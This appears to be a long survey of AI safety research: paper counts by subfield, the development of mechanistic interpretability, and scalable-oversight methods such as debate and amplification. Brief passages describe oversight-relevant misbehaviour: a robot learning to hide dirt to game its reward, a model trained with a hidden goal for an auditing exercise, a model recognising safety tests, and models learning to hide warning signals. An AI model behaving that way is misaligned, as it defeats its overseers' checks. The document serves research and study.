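Most of the papers fall into a few subfields. In the table, interpretability includes mechanistic work and other studies of how models represent information. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures, and alignment training means training a model to behave as intended. Safeguards are protections such as filters.

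| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
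| Everything else | 212 (9%) | 226 (10%) |

Conference papers are a poor measure of dangerous-capability evaluation. Interpretability has 12 to 69 times as many papers, but about 120 people worked at organisations that the 2025 headcount classed under interpretability, and about 100 at those it classed as evaluators. Neither staff figure is exact, because the headcount gave each organisation a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers, for example, count under interpretability. Still, the gap in papers is far too large for staffing alone to explain. Evaluators often publish their results as reports, and *Whose Safety?* also excludes the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

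The two datasets differ on the early years. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and monitoring made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 and 33% in 2025. The difference probably comes from how *Whose Safety?* categorizes work on image classifiers, which were the main targets of early robustness research. It counts making an image classifier robust as reliability, but making a large language model robust as safety.

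That rule also inflates the growth rate, because a researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would enter the safety count without changing specialty. Work on attacking or constraining models, including safeguards and evaluations, rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as companies released chatbots to the public. The increase includes both new research and older research redirected at chatbots.

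Some subfields published more papers even as their share of safety papers fell. Interpretability and monitoring grew from about 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how ideal agents would reason and make decisions, grew only from about six papers to eight, and its share fell from 18% to 0.6%. The three-conference data include only nine papers on AI control, which tries to keep models from causing harm even if they are misaligned.

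### A broader definition

How a study defines AI safety affects its results more than labelling errors do. *Whose Safety?* reclassified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety in their study of co-authorship. Under its narrower definition, only 27% counted as safety, while 32% were classed as general machine learning, 31% as reliability and 10% as ethics.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses an even broader definition, covering safety, security and related concerns, and includes articles from far beyond the main conferences. It counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, while the three-conference dataset has 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. ETO's annual count rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or 33% a year, compared with 83% a year for the three-conference count from 2019 to 2023. Even by ETO's count, safety made up only about 2% of AI research. Both datasets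 show a small field growing quickly, but how small and how quickly depends on the definition of safety and the publications counted.

In ETO's more recent figures, growth varies widely by country. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of articles with an American author rose by 66%, or 11% a year, and the number with a Chinese author rose by 365%, or 36% a year, even though ETO counts only articles in English or with English titles and abstracts. India's rose almost sixteenfold. A headcount drawn mostly from American and British organisations would miss much of this growth. But the kind of work may differ too. The ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, so some of this literature is probably about the reliability of ordinary products.

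The two ETO releases should not be joined into one series. In the earlier release, 30% of the 45,000 articles, about 13,500, had authors at American organisations. The later release lists 11,829 such articles over an equally long period starting a year later. American output was rising, so the later total should have been higher. ETO probably changed its data or its classifier between releases.

### Comparison with earlier fields

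The number of safety papers grew faster than the number of staff, mainly because new authors came from outside safety organisations. The three conferences accepted 0.16 safety papers per technical researcher in the 2022 headcount and 1.24 per researcher in the 2025 headcount, a rise too large to come from higher productivity alone. By 2026, only about one safety paper in six had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. AI tools may also have sped up the writing of some recent papers.

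| Count | Period | Growth a year | Fairest comparison available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at safety organisations | 2022–2025 | 26% | None |
| Technical staff, assuming 30–50 in 2016 | 2016–2025 | 32–40% | Total authors in earlier fields: at most 24–41% in most cases |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2025 | 109% | All papers at the same conferences: 29% |
| Safety articles, broad definition | 2018–2023 | 33% | Life-science publications: about 5% |

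Only the conference papers have a like-for-like comparison, because both counts come from the same conferences in the same years. Safety grew faster than machine learning at those conferences, but the comparison doesn't cover other young fields. ETO's articles and life-science publications are both counted per year, but the life sciences are long established, and almost any young field would grow faster.

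The staff figures suggest that the field has grown at least as fast as young fields usually do, given that the historical totals are cumulative. A yearly count of everyone who has published on AI safety, using one definition throughout, would be better evidence than any figure now available.

The 109% annual growth rate is far above the usual historical range and close to the 118% upper limit for carbon nanotubes, another field that drew on people already trained in neighbouring work. But the historical averages cover at least 13 years, and the safety average covers only six. If the number of safety papers kept growing at 109% a year for 13 years from 2019, the three conferences would accept about 128,000 in 2032, ten times the number of papers they accepted on all topics in 2025.

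## Mechanistic interpretability

Interpretability has more papers at the main machine learning conferences than any other part of AI safety. Its mechanistic branch began with a few people studying one image model by hand. Five years later, it had shared software, public collections of results, and benchmarks. Its researchers still disagree about which parts of a network to study.

### Circuits found by hand

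A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier neurons, using weights learned in training, and outputs a number called its activation. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together perform a recognisable task.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI described circuits in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In one circuit, neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels feed into a neuron that responds to whole cars, with weights that favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Members of the same team later tested their explanation of curve-detecting neurons by setting a new detector's weights by hand instead of training it. The new detector behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence for their explanation, since a wrong one would probably have produced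 a detector that didn't work, but the test covered only one small family of neurons.

Other parts of InceptionV1 were harder to explain. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the layer after the car neuron, the car signal seemed to spread across neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team suggested that the network was saving space, because a network with more concepts to represent than neurons could store each concept as a combination of neurons, with unrelated concepts sharing the same ones. This idea, called superposition, implies that a single neuron is often the wrong thing to study.

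### What it took to explain one kind of sentence

The best-known early circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and three colleagues. They studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually continues with "Mary", and the researchers wanted to know how it does this.

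They used a form of activation patching, which *What can activation patching tell us about adversarial examples* describes as a way to find the components a model uses for a prediction. The researcher runs the model on a normal input and on an altered one, then copies one component's activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes a lot, that component matters. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer:

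1. They chose a measure, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated name. Its average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.
2. They looked for heads that affected this measure directly. Three "name mover" heads attended to "Mary" and copied it to the output, while two others pushed in the opposite direction.
3. They traced what made the name movers choose "Mary". Four other heads steered them away from "John".
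4. They traced how those four heads received the information that "John" had already appeared. Some earlier heads detected the repeated name directly, and others did so in two stages.
5. They switched off the name movers. The measure hardly fell, because eight backup heads took over the job.

The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven groups. To check it, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, which removed any information about the particular sentence. The remaining circuit scored 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They also checked that each head in the circuit made a difference, and that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model had similar effects. The effects were similar for most sets of heads, but a search found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the explanation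 was still incomplete.

All this work explained only how a small, three-year-old model handled one sentence pattern, and it left out the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that contain a language model's neurons. Nobody could explain a whole model by hand at that rate.

### Shared tools

Software removed some of the labour of running experiments. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda began in 2022, loads many open models and lets a researcher read or replace their activations with a few lines of code. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes experiments that used the library to study neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. The experiments took about 20 hours, whereas a researcher starting a similar project in 2020 would have had to write the tools first. The work was part of a fellowship application, and its conclusions are tentative.

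Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the GPT-2 study, then worked with other colleagues to automate the search for circuits. Their 2023 algorithm goes through a model's connections, starting from the output, and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the result. They tried it on a known circuit that completes phrases such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. People still had to choose the task, the test sentences and the cut-off for deletion, and work out what the remaining parts did.

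Automation doesn't settle what the parts should be. Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. It proposed replacing neurons with "features", found by a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. If x is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder calculates a longer list of feature strengths, f, and uses it to rebuild x as x̂:

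f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights (W₁ and W₂) and the offsets (b₁ and b₂) to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The second penalizes active features, so only a few are active at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features, which are usually easier to interpret, but a worse reconstruction. Limiting the size of W₂ prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂. Neither term measures whether a feature makes sense to a person or whether the original network uses it, so researchers have to check both afterwards.

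Anthropic's autoencoder decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones that represent DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were which rated the features far more interpretable than the neurons.

Researchers then moved to larger models. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Its public catalogue let readers view 1,000 randomly chosen features from each training run, as a commenter on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* pointed out. Random samples show what an average feature looks like, whereas papers tend to show the best ones. The same year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers could study features without paying to train their own.

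A list of features does not show how they work together. In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace how one active feature influences another on a single prompt. To make one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute built from features, and add correction terms wherever the substitute gets the activations wrong. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas, which made "Austin" a more likely answer. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

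Attribution graphs work on much larger models than the one in the GPT-2 study, but each covers one prompt instead of a class of sentences. They also don't explain the correction terms or why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Two benchmarks from 2025 made interpretability methods easier to compare. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures and was released with more than 200 autoencoders of different designs. In its results, designs with a better balance of accuracy and sparsity were not reliably better at practical tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether methods can find the right circuit and whether they can locate where a model stores a particular quantity. On the storage test, autoencoder features did no better than the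 model's ordinary activations, which need no extra training.

### Poor results on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and mostly measured how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this was a mistake, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be or what reducing it would make possible.

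In March 2025 the team reported results from practical tests of autoencoders. One test was detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds absent from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was almost perfect. Detectors built from a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team had predicted the opposite because it expected a readable detector to be more robust. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team decided to make autoencoders a lower priority.

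Other groups found similar problems in early 2025. One study compared autoencoder-based classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, including some with few examples or wrong labels, where one might expect readable features to help. The autoencoder-based classifiers had no consistent advantage. AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford, tested methods for detecting concepts in a model and for steering its behaviour towards them. Prompting was the best way to steer, and autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

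Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features received interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models, even though the random models had learned nothing. A high score may therefore partly reflect patterns in the text, and is not proof by itself that the model has learned to compute that feature.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that most of these tests involved concepts the researchers had already chosen, and anyone who knows what to look for can collect labelled examples and train a probe. They argue that autoencoders are for finding things nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind largely accepts this, and credits autoencoders with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and that models sometimes plan ahead. Autoencoder designs have also improved. In SAEBench,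 a newer design called Matryoshka scored slightly worse on the traditional measures but separated concepts much better.

The reply is reasonable, but discovery is harder to score because the right answer is usually unknown. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, some of them using autoencoders, but all three could also search the training data, so the exercise does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

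### Full understanding or useful results

These disappointments led to a dispute about what the subfield is for. The ambitious position is that researchers should try to fully understand how networks work. The pragmatic position is that they should use whatever partial understanding they have to solve safety problems, and judge methods by how well they help solve them.

Google DeepMind adopted the pragmatic position in 2025, giving several reasons to doubt that complete reverse-engineering is near. The reconstruction errors of autoencoders show no sign of disappearing. Networks also compensate for disabled components, as the backup heads in GPT-2 did, so disabling a component can give a misleading picture of its importance. Newer models work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is more to explain. Meanwhile, simple methods have been useful without full understanding.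 When Anthropic needed to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests, the best method used a direction in the model's activations calculated from one pair of prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it.

The team now recommends starting with a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. It also recommends trying the simplest method first and inventing new ones only if that fails. The team still welcomes work driven by curiosity, but gives itself about two weeks before looking for a task that would test the idea.

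Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the ambitious goal of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what a program is doing at each step, and compares testing a model from outside to adding print statements and guessing. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

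Gao's main evidence of progress is a method that trains models with very few connections. The GPT-2 name circuit involved over two dozen heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels in total. The new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and they pass a somewhat stricter test. But the models trained this way are small and built to be readable, and Gao only expects that the method could extend to existing models. Gao also concedes that every current interpretability method scores zero under the strictest tests available.

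One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter added that if the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it is hard to see how this differs from pragmatic interpretability. Another thought pragmatic methods would reach a limit, because developers who train a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, so if both compete on the same short-term tasks, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

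Much of the disagreement is about how soon research should produce results. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five years. One of Gao's supporters considers an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, so the two can judge the same research differently and both be right.

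The large companies have been moving towards pragmatic interpretability. Wiblin, who interviewed Google DeepMind's Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put 30 to 60 full-time equivalents in pragmatic interpretability. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's team, whose main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, announced a similar change. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less.

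### Back to neurons

While the companies were lowering their ambitions, some researchers concluded that networks had always been easier to understand than people had thought. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisited the 2020 work on InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that the team misread its own evidence. The car signal did reach the dog neurons, but no later neuron recovered it from them, so the network was not storing the car there. Cammarata knows of no published circuit that does show this kind of storage.

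The circuit example helped persuade researchers to stop trying to understand networks through individual neurons, yet for six years nobody seems to have published a replication or a correction. There was also other evidence for superposition, since researchers had produced it in small artificial networks and early attempts to interpret individual neurons in language models had gone badly.

Cammarata attributes the messy neurons in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". A preliminary audit found that about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

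The 90% figure is far above earlier estimates, but they measured different things:

| Year | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic's language models | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons, or 60% with a modified design |
| 2023 | Anthropic's one-layer model | A person rates each neuron from 0 to 14 | The median neuron scored 0 |
| 2023 | An OpenAI language model | AI-written explanations | About 1.7% of neurons, on the most generous measure |
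| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | One main job per pole | About 90% of poles |

The 2022 figures are from *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, and the others are from Cammarata. The models, the tools and the definition of an interpretable neuron all changed between these tests, so the table cannot show how much of the rise is real. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what counts as one thing.

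Other work better supports studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe circuits as sparsely as autoencoder features do, without a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. For both of these unrelated inputs, it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

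Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed evidence the same month. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, another model could also distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

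Those results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear function, nobody could understand the model's answer by reading 286,000 descriptions.

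Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Hilton's figure does not contradict Cammarata's, since someone can know what most parts of a model do without knowing how they produce its behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that part of the subfield's original purpose was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

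Like autoencoders, neurons have struggled to outperform other methods on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Matching those methods is a better result for neurons than it would be for an autoencoder, which has to be trained first.

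### Growth in papers

The subfield has kept growing through these arguments. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose from 143 in July 2024 to 320 in December 2025 and 801 in July 2026 (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*). That is growth of 137% a year. The 2025 edition drew more than 600 people, and the organisers built the 2026 program partly around the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious approaches (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*).

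Useful research has grown more slowly than submissions. Single-author papers rose from about 9% to 24% of submissions and tended to contain more AI-generated text. The organisers rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review, for incomprehensible abstracts or badly fabricated references. Excluding single-author papers, submissions still grew from about 130 to about 610, or by 116% a year.

Papers accepted at main conferences have passed a stricter review than workshop papers. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted papers by keyword at five conferences and found 13 on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, a growth rate of 177% a year. The total number of papers at those conferences grew by 28% a year, so the topic's share rose from about 0.1% to 0.5%. The keyword method probably misses many papers that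 use other terms. Adding this count to the workshop's would count some papers twice, because the workshop also accepts papers that ICML has already accepted (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300–500 papers a year by 2027. They flagged it partly because its recent growth resembled the early growth of topics such as diffusion models, which generate images. But when they applied the same criteria to data from 2022, only 27% of the topics they flagged tripled by 2025.

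### Maturity without a settled unit

Since 2020 the subfield has moved from studying neurons to studying features, and partly back. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers also still lack a clear account of what a circuit is and where one ends. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) had already called for clearer concepts and common standards. In January 2025, a group of 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits published a list of open problems, including how to divide a network into parts.

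A field can be mature even if its basic unit of analysis changes. Geneticists have redefined the gene several times while keeping what they knew about inheritance. Maturity depends on how much of a field's methods and findings survive each change. Activation patching works on heads, neurons and features alike, and the 2022 finding that certain heads in GPT-2 copy names does not depend on whether features or neurons are the better unit. MIB can test features and neurons on the same task. Groups also build on each other's tools quickly. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released a better version of a method for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, along with code and an online demonstration. The new version included an improvement published separately as the R-lens.

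Other results hold up less well. A catalogue of millions of autoencoder features is much less useful if those features are not the parts the network uses. Almost every study has scored the interpretability of units differently, and random networks can do well on some of these scores. Mechanistic interpretability has the shared tools of a maturing science and better tests of cause and effect than it had in 2020, but it still lacks an agreed way to tell whether an explanation of a large model is right, and faster growth in the number of papers will not provide one.

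## Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight had its name and three of its best-known methods by 2018, two years before the interpretability paper *Zoom In* described circuits in an image model. Researchers have since published about four times as many papers on interpretability as on scalable oversight at the main conferences. Developers have publicly adopted only the simplest form of scalable oversight, in which one model criticises another's work.

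### A problem that became harder

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem of training an AI system when checking its work properly takes too long to do often. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot wants an office that would still seem clean after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend hours inspecting the office after every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained this way may learn to hide dirt instead of removing it. As one remedy, they suggested showing the robot its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and having it learn to do well on the rest.

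RLHF also gets more training signal from a limited number of human judgements, but that doesn't help when people would still judge wrongly after hours of inspection. By 2022 the definition of scalable oversight had shifted towards this harder case. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

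### Three proposals from 2018

All three proposals use AI to help people supervise AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules of debate in *AI safety via debate*:

1. Two AI systems see a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

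After being trained through debate, a system can answer questions without holding one. The method depends on the claim that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

One of their examples is counting the primes below one million. The answer is 78,498, but the judge can only add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime. One debater, Alice, falsely answers 78,499. She then has to say how many of those primes are in each half of the range. If she gives the correct figure for the lower half, 41,538, she has to claim 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many. The other debater, Bob, points to the upper half. They repeat this process with the half Bob picks each time, and after at most 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks it and finds that Alice lied, without having to check any other number. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false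 count to point to.

Iterated amplification has no opponents. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, train a model on answers that a person produces with the model's own help:

1. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.
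3. This imitator, working with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give the same answers directly, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model's answers are random, so the person does all the useful work. Once the model can handle easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those next.

In recursive reward modelling, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a user first trains an assistant on a task that people can judge unaided. That assistant then helps the user judge a system trained on a harder task, and the process repeats. To train a system to write fantasy novels, for example, the user might rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess character development. The paper left open whether the mistakes of early assistants would lead to larger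 mistakes later.

### The complexity-theory analogy

Irving and his co-authors supported debate with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, they replaced the human judge with a program, H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, q. In the formulas below, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every reply y".

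| Statements the judge hears | The answer is "yes" if | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P: problems the judge can solve alone |
| One, from Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP: problems whose solutions the judge can check |
| Two, from Alice and then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe it is far larger than NP. In theory, then, a limited judge could supervise vastly more capable systems.

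The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final step. Human judges are less reliable, partly because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The proof also does not show whether training would produce perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues called the argument an analogy and said that experiments would be needed to determine whether debate works. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the PSPACE conclusion as "tempting" and argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

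### Experiments without people

None of the 2018 papers tested its proposal on the tasks it was meant for. The debate paper used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images. The debaters used no language and found their moves by searching through possible games instead of through training. According to the paper, dialogue systems were still too far below human performance for debates in ordinary language.

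Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the experiment could not show whether people can split real problems this way.

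### Summarising whole novels

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the first large test with people. Versions of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. At each stage, people compared summaries using only the text the model had worked from, so nobody had to read an entire novel to train the model. Reading the whole book would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

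For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Training on all levels of the process did not help, and the last model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Some errors came from splitting up the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for someone's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, summarized this as a marriage proposal. Small details that build up over many chapters can also be lost because no single chapter summary has room for them. Amplification and recursive reward modelling could have the same difficulty with any task whose parts depend closely on one another.

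### Mixed results for debate

Early tests of debate with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for each of two possible answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments written by professional writers. Its 16 selected judges had access to the text and up to five minutes per decision. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with both rounds of arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

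In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with questions from the same collection. Language models debated for three rounds and could support their claims with verified quotations from the story, which the judges could not read. For comparison, other judges questioned a "consultant", a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

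| Judges | No arguments | Consultant | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with limited time to read the text (Parrish) | 74.8% | – | 72.2% | – |
| People without the text (Khan) | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Language models without the text (Khan) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Much of the improvement from 60% to 88% probably came from the quotations, since people who cannot read a story learn something from any part of it. Parrish's judges could look at the text themselves, so they had less to gain from quotations. The comparison with consultants is fairer because they could also quote the text, and debate still led by 10 percentage points among human judges. Judges also became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Supporters of debate had hoped for this result because models are likely to become more persuasive.

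*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with language models as both debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge was a weaker model with the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Future overseers may well be in that position, with access to the facts but less ability to reason about them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training might improve the judges, since models get far more practice answering questions than judging debates.

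### Learning from a weaker supervisor

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company later disbanded, tried a different approach. Instead of improving the supervisor, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much a strong model could learn from a poor one. They trained a small model on correct answers, used its imperfect answers to train a larger model, and compared the result with a copy of the larger model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

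share recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4 also typically recovered half of the gap when it learned standard language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when it was encouraged to make confident predictions. GPT-4 could already do much of what the tasks required, so it did not copy all of its supervisor's mistakes.

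Results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. They also warned that their set-up might be too easy, because GPT-4's training text included a great deal of human-level work, while a future model's would contain no superhuman answers. A future model might also be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors.

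### Critics for code

OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, was closer to a product. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so the researchers knew in advance what a good critique should mention. They then used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4 to write critiques.

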